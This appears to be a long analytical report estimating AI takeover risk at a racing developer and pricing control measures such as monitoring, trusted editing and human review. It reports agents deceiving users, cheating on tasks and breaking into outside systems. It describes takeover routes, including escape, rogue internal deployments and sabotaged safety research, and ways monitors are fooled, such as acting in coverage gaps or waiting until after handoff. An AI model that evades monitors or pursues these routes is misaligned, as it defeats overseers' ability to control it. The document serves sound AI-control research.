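The most detailed of the high estimates also come from a small circle. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are colleagues, and *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* lists Greenblatt and Kokotajlo among the people behind *AI 2040*. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views separately. The same article credits the group with a strong forecasting record, which is a good reason to take its members seriously on the pace of AI progress but a weaker reason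 to trust them on takeover, where they have no record to judge.

Shlegeris has described how such surroundings affected him. His estimate had once been far higher, so 10 to 20% felt low, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic. He realised his error mostly by talking to Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI labs. The error was in how the number felt to him, not in its size, but a person's sense of what is normal can easily affect both.

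### A range to carry forward

A reasonable starting range for the rushed developer is 20% to 70%, with 40% as a working figure. The low end is the top of Shlegeris's range, which assumed a safety plan that this company has no time to carry out well. The high end is slightly below Greenblatt's 75% because the company does at least some alignment work. The 40% is also a judgement. It is below Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" because the pessimists' views are not independent of each other and capable forecasters strongly disagree with them.

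Suppose that, in a race and without control measures, a dangerously misaligned AI would have an 80% chance of taking over. A starting risk of 20% then means a 25% chance that the company's AIs, or their successors, are dangerously misaligned. A starting risk of 40% means a 50% chance, and 70% means a chance of almost 90%. Readers who find one of these figures implausible can change it and recalculate the starting risk.

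Readers who find the sceptics convincing should redo the calculation from 1%, which is about what 0.12% becomes under the assumptions above. Someone undecided between 1% and 40% could act on the average, about 20%. An analyst should still report both results, since nearly all of the benefit of control comes from the case in which the danger is real. Stating any reduction both as a fraction of the starting risk and in percentage points also lets readers who start from another number redo the calculation.

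## Separating the risk that control can reach from the risk it cannot

Control measures at one company can only prevent takeovers that involve that company's AIs, and only while people still supervise those AIs. A starting risk of 40% may therefore include a large part that no monitor could remove. Estimating the size of that part requires dividing the risk into routes, the ways a misaligned AI at the company could end up with lasting power.

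### Routes that run through the company

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap puts first the corruption of successor models, through which an AI could pass on its own aims. Developers will probably give AIs this opportunity by using them heavily to design the next model's algorithms and generate its training data. Sabotage of safety research comes next, because the company is counting on AI labour to solve alignment. If the AI deliberately does that work badly, the company may hand off to misaligned systems that it believes are safe, or have to gamble on systems it knows too little about.

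Gaining political influence inside the company ranks third only because it seems somewhat harder. An AI that effectively ran the company could get people to switch off the safeguards, which would be equivalent to a rogue internal deployment the size of the whole company. Escape ranks fourth because an AI cut off from the company's compute would have to obtain a huge amount of compute illegally, join forces with another AI project, or cause a catastrophe with very little compute.

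An AI could use a rogue internal deployment to pursue several of these routes. Unmonitored copies could experiment with ways of planting hidden aims in a successor, and then plant them. They could also do the alignment research they might need to make the successor loyal to them. Preventing such deployments is therefore worth more than their role in any one route suggests. How dangerous the copies are depends on how much compute they have, which systems they can change and how long they last.

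Companies categorise the risks differently. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models, which the blogger thezvi reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers eight risk pathways. Six concern sabotaged safety research, tampering with future models, escape and rogue internal deployments. The other two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Political influence inside Anthropic has no separate entry. Google DeepMind's taxonomy has three categories: loss of control, work sabotage and direct harm. Fortune describes it as closely modelled on a standard catalogue of hackers' behaviour.

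These differences matter because, as Thezvi argues, a company that has dealt with every route on its list can't claim on that basis to be safe. It prepared for those routes, so its success against them is little evidence of how it would cope with an unexpected one. An estimator should allow for unlisted routes and expect the safeguards to work less well against them.

### METR's test of four companies

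The best evidence on whether agents could start a rogue deployment comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

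METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on which non-public facts METR could publish. It then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity.

To assess means, METR tested agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges (*Progress Report*, 2026). Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. In a video for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) describes a small test of this weakness. A METR researcher wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models could hardly tell which were which, so they are unlikely to come up with an effective strategy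 themselves.

The evidence on motive is more alarming but easier to misread. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR's report documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Once METR had made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

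Wiblin thinks the main reason an agent might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026 is to get more compute, because agents work under compute limits and training rewards them for appearing to succeed. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. So "motive" here means a motive to run unauthorised copies, which is only weak evidence of a motive to take over.

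On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which makes their reasoning easier to monitor. A METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model and found he could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning.

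Rein estimated that a rogue model would be caught within days, or weeks at most, because it would need many actions to achieve anything meaningful. Staff could then find and reverse most of what it had done.

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. In Wiblin's account of what Rein found at Anthropic, "small" means roughly enough compute to run one copy of a frontier model. The agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

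Both tests of robustness depend on how the company responds. This makes the finding less reassuring for a rushed developer, where ten people with little influence may notice something odd but fail to get anyone to stop work and investigate. Wiblin similarly adds the condition that the company cares about the problem and is alert.

METR is also open about the limits of its pilot. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't use the report to decide which of the four companies was best protected.

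The finding is also getting old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second edition seems to have appeared by early November. That autumn it published narrower work on single companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

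METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence for this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative in its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

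None of this work repeats the robustness test across four companies. Anyone estimating the risk from late-2026 models can assume that the agents are able to start a small rogue deployment, but should not assume that they are still too clumsy to keep it going.

### Sudden harms and slow ones

Stealing a model's weights takes a few actions, and some of them are plainly wrong, so a single alert can stop the theft if somebody acts before the copy leaves the network. There is no similarly clear point to intervene in poor safety research. An agent might overlook a promising idea, call a weak result inconclusive, or spend a week on the less useful of two experiments, all of which honest researchers also do.

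People can still detect slow sabotage, but they need many cases. If an honest agent does poor work on 10% of its research tasks and a saboteur on 15%, then in 100 tasks the honest agent would average 10 failures and the saboteur 15, a difference that luck could easily produce. In 1,000 tasks, they would average 100 and 150, a difference that luck would almost never produce. But somebody competent has to grade all 1,000 tasks, and the company must know the honest failure rate, which it may have no honest model of the same ability to measure from.

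Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that an AI that deliberately holds back would probably get caught over time. He is less confident about AIs that do poor work because they aren't motivated to do better. He thinks this clearly happens to some extent, but doubts it is a serious problem by itself yet.

The routes also differ in how long people have to respond:

| Route | What a monitor could see | When a response comes too late |
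|---|---|---|
| Corrupting successors | A few suspicious changes to training code or data, or many small ones | When the company starts relying on the successor |
| Sabotaging safety research | Mediocre work, rarely conclusive | When the company acts on the results, at handoff or before |
| Gaining political influence | Persuasive advice, which may look like good advice | When those who would object can no longer stop the AI |
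| Escaping | An unauthorised transfer of data | When the copy leaves the company's network |
| Rogue internal deployment, as a step towards these | Computing jobs that nobody requested | When it has altered other systems or can survive an investigation |

A monitor that reads records the next morning is too slow to stop an escape but may be fast enough to protect a successor model that is still weeks from use. It could also be fast enough to catch sabotaged research, though speed is little help if the records show no sign of sabotage. A rushed developer also lacks the weeks it would need to compare many pieces of research.

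### What control does not reach

Control ends at handoff. From then on, the AIs in charge have to keep each new generation aligned while staying ahead of less careful rivals, or find some way to hold those rivals back. They could fail at this without any ill will.

According to the roadmap, most companies will probably keep building more capable systems until people are too slow to follow what is happening, rather than choose a date for handoff. A rushed developer could reach that point early and without noticing, and its control measures would stop being effective while still formally in force.

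Even so, control can reach some of the takeovers that finish after handoff. If an AI plants a hidden aim in its successor in March, and the successor seizes power the following year, stopping the change in March would have prevented the takeover. But if the takeover happened because the AIs' honest safety research wasn't good enough, blocking their actions would not have helped. An estimator can sort cases by asking whether stopping a harmful action before handoff would have prevented the takeover.

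The company's monitors also can't protect anyone from a rival's models. Whether to deduct that risk depends on the starting estimate. If the estimate is a 40% risk of takeover by any company's AI, and half of that risk comes from rivals, control can reach at most half of it. If the 40% covers only takeovers that begin at the rushed developer, the rivals' share is already excluded and shouldn't be deducted again. A company can, however, stop its own AIs from sabotaging another developer's research, so that pathway on Anthropic's list remains within reach.

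The starting risk doesn't include misuse by people. If a faction used obedient AIs to seize power, that would be a coup, which may be just as bad as AI takeover but is a separate danger. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's safety policy had until then come into force mainly to address high-stakes misuse by people, whereas the report deals with AIs that act harmfully by themselves. A monitor might also catch some human plotters, but that benefit should be counted separately.

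Control can reach harm without scheming more easily than it may seem. Thezvi argues that most of the damage in the failures that led to the Hugging Face attack was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process, and criticises Anthropic for concentrating on intentional harm. A safeguard that blocks tampering with training works regardless of the agent's reasons. If incidental damage to training could give a later model dangerous aims, preventing that damage counts as part of the takeover risk that control can reach.

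### The formula and its factors

The later estimate uses this formula:

**reduction = starting risk × reachable share × coverage × detection rate × timely response**

The reachable share is the fraction of the starting risk that perfect control would remove by stopping every harmful action by the company's own AIs before handoff. The last three factors are the chances that a safeguard sees a harmful action, that it flags what it sees, and that somebody then stops the action in time.

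The result is in percentage points, and dividing it by the starting risk gives the fraction removed. Because the factors are multiplied, that fraction can be much lower than any one of them. If the reachable share and the three factors after it are all 80%, control removes only 41% of the starting risk.

Shah and Flynn propose measuring nearly the same three quantities for Google's own agents: coverage, recall and time-to-response. Their time-to-response is a duration, but the formula takes a probability, so the estimator has to compare the duration with the time available on each route. An average response of six hours could be fast enough to stop tampering with a successor but too slow to stop an escape. If a company measures recall as the share it catches of all misaligned behaviour, monitored or not, that figure already includes coverage, and multiplying by coverage again would understate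 the benefit.

Anthropic's risk report uses a related formula, which thezvi calls an accounting identity. It multiplies the probability of a given kind of misalignment by the expected harm and by the fraction of harm that remains after safeguards. Thezvi accepts that this is true by definition but doubts its usefulness when nobody can measure the terms. The same objection applies to the formula used here. It can't supply missing evidence, but it makes a missing number hard to overlook, such as when a company reports an impressive detection rate but has never measured its coverage.

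### When multiplying misleads

Each factor has to describe the actions that could lead to takeover, which may differ from ordinary ones. For coverage, METR estimated in its October 2026 pilot at OpenAI that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. That range applies if harmful actions are spread evenly across that traffic. But a scheming AI that knows where the gaps are will act there, so the coverage of its harmful actions could be close to zero.

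Estimated detection rates can be too high for a similar reason, since a monitor may catch clumsy mistakes but miss careful sabotage. Thezvi adds that companies already see and tolerate a good deal of misaligned behaviour. An action that is part of a takeover attempt may set off an alert but look like something agents do every day.

Response time also includes the delay before anyone notices. In the incidents of summer 2026, detection took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. OpenAI's models needed only a weekend to break into Hugging Face. These incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities, so they are imperfect evidence about agents doing ordinary work.

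Multiplying the average takeover risk by the average share of it that control stops can give the wrong answer even if both averages are correct. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the company's AI is a weak schemer, the takeover risk is 10%, and control stops 90% of it. In the other, the AI is a strong schemer, the risk is 70%, and control stops 10% of it. The average risk is 40% and control stops 50% on average, so multiplying the averages gives a reduction of 20 percentage points. The true reduction is 9 points in the first case and 7 in the second, or 8 on average. This error usually overstates the benefit of control, because the abilities that make an AI dangerous are much the same as those that help it get past a monitor.

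Repeated attempts can help or hurt control. Anthropic argues that an AI would have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, and that the company would probably catch it at least once. If a scheme takes 20 monitored actions and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each, the chance of at least one flag is 88%. But if the monitor cannot detect that type of action, all 20 may pass. One flag is also enough only if the company then investigates and ends the scheme. If the company only corrects the flagged action, the AI can try again.

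Some measures don't fit the formula well because they work without an alert. According to Wiblin, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the model weights, which makes theft harder even if no monitor notices the attempt. Trusted editing corrects a suspicious change before anyone uses it, so detection and response happen in one step. An estimator should work out separately how much such measures reduce the risk, then apply the monitoring factors only to the remaining risk.

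The formula also leaves out deterrence. An AI that expects to get caught may never try, in which case control prevents harm without catching anything. But the AI may instead wait until after handoff. According to the roadmap, waiting is likely to look more attractive when copies of an AI share the same aims or coordinate well, because each copy can count on the others to carry the plan forward. If the AI waits, some of the risk that control seems to remove is only postponed until control no longer works.

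Estimators can reduce these problems by applying the formula to each route separately and adding the results, provided that the reachable shares don't overlap. In a single average, good protection against escape could hide poor protection against sabotaged research, which is the more serious danger according to the roadmap.

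## Pricing the measures in compute, delay and lost usefulness

A company has to give something up to raise any of the last three factors in the formula. It can improve coverage by having a monitor read more of what its agents do, which takes compute. It can make a timely response more likely by having agents wait for approval, which slows their work. Control might therefore need only a manageable amount of compute but cause far too much delay, or the reverse.

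Model usage is the compute that the checkers consume. Delay is the time an action waits before it takes effect. Lost work is good output that a safeguard blocks or makes worse by rewriting. Engineering time goes into building the safeguards and connecting them to the company's systems. Friction is the trouble the safeguards cause everyone else. The safeguards also need people to review alerts, and a rushed company can't quickly hire more reviewers.

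A safety team's share of compute covers only model usage. Control measures also cause delays and make models less useful, and most of that burden falls on colleagues who never agreed to accept a set amount of it. A team with 3% of the compute may therefore still be unable to introduce a measure that makes them wait ten minutes.

### Why Shlegeris thinks many measures are fairly cheap

Shlegeris's optimism in his 80,000 Hours interview is mostly about how hard misalignment is to deal with. Five years earlier, he had thought it would take a brilliant new insight, but by 2025 he thought fairly ordinary precautions would deal with much of it. Most of these precautions, including trusted editing, use models the company already has.

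Another technique is to rerun the agent several times from the same situation and compare its actions. An innocent agent that did something odd will usually do something ordinary on the next try, but an agent halfway through an attack has to continue, or it will have risked getting caught for nothing. The company only needs to do this for actions that a monitor has flagged. If the monitor flags 1% of actions and the company reruns each of them five times, the reruns add about 5% to the agents' compute use.

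This is a good argument that a company could start at once, without waiting for research. It is a weaker argument about compute, delay and lost usefulness, which can be large even when the work needs no new ideas. Shlegeris assumes that the company has a checker that is much cheaper to run than the agent and still good enough to notice what is wrong. He is also considering agents around human level, at a company whose systems let a monitor see what they do.

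He expects companies to refuse burdensome measures, so he looks for low-burden ones. The measures on his list are therefore low-burden partly because he chose them that way, which doesn't show whether such measures are enough.

Small delays also add up. If each of the 40 measures slowed the company's work by only 0.5%, together they would slow it by about 18%. A company with three weeks of slack would use it up in less than 17 weeks. The slowdown would be much smaller if most of the measures ran in the background, so anyone estimating it needs to know which ones make people or agents wait.

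### What each family of measures costs

| Measure | Model usage | Delay | Lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after the fact | The checker's price for everything it reads | Almost none | None, unless an alert stops an agent |
| Monitoring with blocking | The same | Every blocked action waits | Good actions that the monitor stops by mistake |
| Trusted editing | Low, since a weaker model does the reading and rewriting | Short | Quality, wherever the weaker model takes over |
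| Untrusted monitoring | About as much per check as the work checked, plus staged cases | Depends on whether it blocks | Little, since the checker understands the work |

Monitoring after the fact is the least disruptive measure because the agents keep working while the monitor reviews their actions. It mainly requires extra compute, which a safety team can take from its own allocation.

Trusted editing lowers quality more when the trusted model steps in more often. Suppose the agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, but only 30% when the trusted model rewrites its output. If the trusted model rewrites 2% of outputs, the overall success rate falls by one percentage point, to 79%, which most companies could accept. If it rewrites 20%, the rate falls by ten points, to 70%.

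The average may understate the loss. A weak model is most likely to be suspicious of code it doesn't understand, and some of that code will be the clever work the company wanted from the stronger model. The loss per rewrite also grows with each new generation of agents if the trusted model stays the same. The company could avoid this by declaring a newer model trusted, but that would mean accepting more risk.

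Untrusted monitoring avoids this loss in quality but uses more compute. If the checker is a copy of the agent and does as much reasoning as the agent did, the check takes about as much compute as the work. A checker that reads each task once and gives a short verdict uses less. The staged cases that discourage the checker from deliberately giving false verdicts add only about 5% to the compute used for checking if they make up 5% of what it reads.

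OpenAI has been willing to pay for strong monitors. Earlier in 2026, it used GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal agents, according to AiNews. By the autumn, it was basing monitors on GPT-5.6, a family of three models: the flagship Sol, the lower-cost Terra and the cheapest, Luna (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Monitors based on Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on the other two, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the company's October account of its monitoring. OpenAI concedes that part of this advantage came from instructions it had tuned for Sol, and it published no detection rates. Even so, a team that switches to a cheaper monitor shouldn't assume that it will catch as much.

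### The scale of monitoring at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that people can't realistically monitor AI activity without using more AI, which takes additional compute. The best published figure for how much comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Inference means running a model, including to produce text during training. The percentage varies substantially between workloads.

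The 20% is measured against the compute used by the inference being monitored. If that inference used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take 2% of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes monitoring as increasing compute overhead by 20% during development, which could be misread as a fifth of the company's compute.

OpenAI gave the figure in August 2026, and on 29 October it described a tiered system that uses few resources on most activity and more on suspicious cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* sets out the steps. Small classifiers called activation probes scan the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent reconstructs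 what happened and can write and run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, in case they missed something. The reviewer would therefore have to read about 5% of all activity even if the probes never raised a false alarm.

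However, OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the AI reviewer without screening them with probes first. These activities matter most for takeover through the developer, so a rushed company that copied OpenAI's design couldn't count on the probes to save much compute where the risk is greatest.

By late October, the monitoring system covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, as well as all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also covered most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Each extension of coverage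 raises the total overhead even if the rate stays at 20%.

Google DeepMind has published less about cost. Shah and Flynn don't say how much money or time it took to analyse a million coding tasks with their prototype. If reading each task cost a dollar, which is only a guess, the total would be $1 million. The hypothetical company from the budget example, which spends $1 billion on compute every four weeks, could pay for that with one day of a 3% safety budget or about nine days of a 0.3% budget.

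Google also used its analysis to help build a monitor for Gemini Spark, another of its agents. The monitor can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they happen, so some of the resources spent on delayed monitoring also improved the product.

### A day's bill

OpenAI's usage figures give a sense of how much AI work there is to check. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the API list prices that outside customers pay. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the figure at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. The average must be at least $940, since a tenth of the researchers used at least $7,000 each and another four tenths used at least $600. A thousand such researchers would use at least $940,000 a day.

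Suppose the hypothetical company has a thousand researchers who use agents this heavily. It spends about $36 million a day on compute, so 3% of that is $1.07 million a day and 0.3% is $107,000. As in the budget example, assume that a cheaper model costs a tenth as much as the agents for the same amount of text. Assume also that a screen like OpenAI's probes costs 1% as much as the agents and passes a tenth of the activity to a model equal to the agents. Half of that tenth is activity the screen flagged, and half is chosen at random.

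The table shows the daily cost for these researchers' agents and for the larger case in the budget example, where agents use a fifth of the company's compute. The percentages are shares of all company compute.

| Way of checking | Researchers' agents ($1 million of work a day) | Agents using a fifth of all compute ($7.1 million a day) |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model reads everything | $100,000 (0.28%) | $710,000 (2%) |
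| An equal model reads everything | $1 million (2.8%) | $7.1 million (20%) |
| A cheap screen passes a tenth to an equal model | $110,000 (0.31%) | $790,000 (2.2%) |
| OpenAI's reported overhead of 20% | $200,000 (0.56%) | $1.4 million (4%) |

With 3% of the compute, the team can run any of these measures on the researchers' agents, although an equal model would use nearly the whole budget. In the larger case, it can run only the cheaper model or the screen. A team with 0.3% has barely enough compute to run a cheaper model on the researchers' agents, and not enough for anything in the right-hand column.

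Most of the cost of screening comes from reading what the screen passes on. For the researchers' agents, the screen costs $10,000 a day, and the equal model that reads the tenth it passes on costs another $100,000. If false alarms doubled that share, the total would almost double. A screen that raises too many alarms could easily cost more than a cheaper model that reads everything.

The left-hand column could be too high or too low. The company presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers, which would make the true share of compute smaller. But $940 is a minimum for the average researcher, and the column leaves out training and evaluations, which OpenAI also monitors. At 20% overhead, a 3% budget is enough to monitor agents that use up to 15% of the company's compute, and a 0.3% budget is enough for 1.5%.

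Usage is also growing quickly. Before June, OpenAI's research agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers, according to The Next Web. By mid-August they did 3.1 working days for every day of human work. If agent use at the hypothetical company tripled, reading the work of the researchers' agents with a cheaper model would cost $300,000 a day, or 0.84% of compute. The team with 0.3% of compute would then have to leave nearly two thirds of that work unread.

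### Which cost grows fastest

Delay probably grows fastest as models improve, especially when an agent has to wait for a person, because people can't speed up along with the models the way automated checks can. Shlegeris imagines a company whose AIs each work about 15 times as fast as a human. At that speed, an agent could do five hours of human work in the 20 minutes it spends waiting for approval.

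Shah and Flynn's plan ties its precautions to what a model can do, with four levels for how well the model could evade detection and three for how much harm it could cause. The plan blocks only high-risk actions until they are approved, so agents will also have to wait more often as they become capable of more dangerous actions.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day's work and 1% of them need a person's approval, which takes 20 minutes each time. The agent spends just over three hours waiting. If its successor takes three times as many actions and 2% of them need approval, a day's work involves 20 hours of waiting, a sixfold increase, while the usage bill only triples. The company can reduce the idle time by giving the agent other work while it waits, though this doesn't help when everything else depends on the blocked step.

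Blocking a large training run is even more expensive. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If a run uses a tenth of the hypothetical company's compute and its chips sit idle during a pause, each half-hour costs about $74,000. A single half-hour pause over a false alarm would therefore cost more than two thirds of the daily compute budget of a safety team that gets 0.3% of the company's compute.

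Monitoring could also take more compute for each piece of work. Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says was unintentional, according to Axios. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's work on preparing for self-improving AI, called Astra "an important decrease in monitorability" in a post quoted by The Stack. If a model's written reasoning provides less information, monitoring has to include closer checks of the model's actions or checks of its internal activity, and either could take more compute than reading the reasoning.

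### Engineering time and friction

OpenAI says that securing its research systems after the Hugging Face attack took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It first stopped frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, but its engineers then had to review the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

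Some Astra workloads could restart under the new controls, but others needed changes. In mid-August, a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI prioritized those used for safety and alignment research. Much of this work was ordinary computer security that would have been worth doing even if nobody suspected the models of scheming, but it would still have taken a rushed developer weeks.

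A small team would struggle with a job like this. If a company had 200 workloads and each took an engineer two days, the job would take 400 engineer-days, twice what ten people can do in four weeks. Buying more compute would do little to shorten it. AI agents could do part of the engineering, and OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, but someone would then have to check the agents' changes to the safeguards.

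Friction is harder to measure because most of it never appears in a budget. For example, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after it misbehaved. An employee who posts as roon said the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress, and thezvi thought it was bad news that such a decision counted as good news. This suggests that staff will accept some inconvenience when management decides on it. A team of ten with no authority over its colleagues would have found it much harder to withdraw the system.

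### How a race changes the prices

A race makes delay much more damaging to a company but has less effect on the damage from giving up compute. Suppose a company gives 3% of its compute to monitoring for four weeks. If its progress is proportional to the compute it has left, it loses about 20 hours, compared with a full week for a one-week pause. If the company has three weeks of slack, the monitoring uses up 4% of it and the pause uses up a third. If it had a year of slack, the pause would use up only 2%.

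Compute is still limited in a race, because a company can't buy many more chips within a few weeks, and chips used for monitoring can't be used for training. OpenAI is also bearing the cost of monitoring itself, at least for now; eWeek reports, citing a company spokesperson, that OpenAI will not pass it directly to customers. A rival that does no monitoring can therefore run the same amount of inference more cheaply. But a delay of a few weeks could put OpenAI behind, while it can lose some money every day and still stay in front.

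Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives an economic reason why companies might race even when they understand the danger. In his model, two players compete to deploy very powerful AI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. Each player therefore faces the same harm from a catastrophe whether it goes first or waits, so only the prize affects its choice.

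In an example with invented numbers, the company that deploys first gets 100 if all goes well, and its rival gets nothing. Whoever deploys first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each company loses 1,000. A company that goes first can expect 90 from the prize and a loss of 100 from the risk of catastrophe, or −10 overall. If it waits, its rival takes the same risk and it can expect −100. Going first is better by 90, even though the company expects to lose by doing so. If each company would lose 10,000 instead, the company can expect −910 from going first and −1,000 from waiting, so going first is still better by 90.

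Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He treats safety work as something that slows players down, which gives players in such a race a reason to drop it. On this argument, a company would first cut the safeguards that delay deployment and might keep those that only use compute.

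The argument assumes that the risk is the same whoever deploys, which control measures are supposed to change. Suppose they cut the company's own risk in the first example from 10% to 5%, while its rival's stays at 10%. Going first is then worth 45 with the measures, compared with −10 without them. The company should accept the measures even if the delay gives its rival up to a 38% chance of getting there first. If it cares only about the prize and ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to it, it should accept no more than about a 5% chance. The measures therefore make sense mainly for a company that takes the risk from its own deployment seriously and believes that they work.

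Tan also discusses Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Their model covers players who have not yet decided whether to race. The rushed developer is already racing, like the players in Tan's model, although its rivals might still agree to slow down with it.

Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of extinction, will fail to deter companies from racing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents attacked real organisations, and OpenAI said in November that its new safety requirements slow its releases. This is more restraint than Tan's model suggests, but the pauses were short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune, and training resumed on 1 October.

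OpenAI's monitoring also fits the idea that companies prefer safeguards that don't slow them down. Its monitors work alongside training, so a run doesn't have to wait for every investigation to finish. But according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour, because penalising the model could teach it to hide what it is doing. That concern might have led OpenAI to the same design without a race.

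Carroll has argued that everyone would benefit if companies agreed on a limit to how difficult models can be to monitor, to avoid a race to the bottom. A cautious company would then lose less ground to its rivals, since they would be bound by the same limit. No such agreement held back Astra, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations within about a week of his warning.

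## Staffing human review

People have to decide what to do about the alerts that remain after automated checks. The company's review capacity is the number of flagged cases they can examine properly in a day. More compute doesn't increase this capacity, and hiring can't increase it much within a few weeks, because new reviewers first have to learn what normal work at the company looks like.

### How many reviewers the alerts require

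Suppose a developer runs 30,000 AI agents, the count Anthropic gave in September 2026. The other numbers here are assumptions. Each agent produces 100 reviewable records a day, such as commands or changes to files. The monitor flags 0.1% of them, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to examine each flagged record and can do this for six hours a day.

The agents then produce 3 million records a day, of which the monitor flags 3,000. Reviewing the flagged records takes 750 hours, which requires 125 people each reviewing for six hours a day. A team of ten has 60 hours a day, enough to review 240 flagged records, or 8% of them.

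The 8% figure is too high because agents also work at weekends. They generate 21,000 alerts a week, and ten reviewers working five days clear 1,200 of them, or less than 6%. Clearing them all would take 175 reviewers. If the ten reviewers spend half their time building the monitor, as in the budget example, they clear less than 3%.

The number of reviewers needed is proportional to each input, so readers can substitute their own figures. If the monitor flags only 0.01% of records, 13 people can handle a day's alerts. If each case takes two hours, the company needs 1,000 reviewers.

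Fifteen minutes is probably too short for the cases that matter most. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which nobody can follow in 15 minutes. A brief review may be enough to dismiss an agent that misread its instructions, but some cases will still look bad afterwards. If 1% of all cases need a further full day each, the ten reviewers can handle about 194 cases a day instead of 240.

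A large company has enough people, in principle, to review all 3,000 cases a day. If it had 1,000 researchers, each would review three cases, which would take 45 minutes, or almost a tenth of the working day. Reviewers are scarce partly because the ten people in Shlegeris's scenario don't have the authority to ask their colleagues for anything like that much time.

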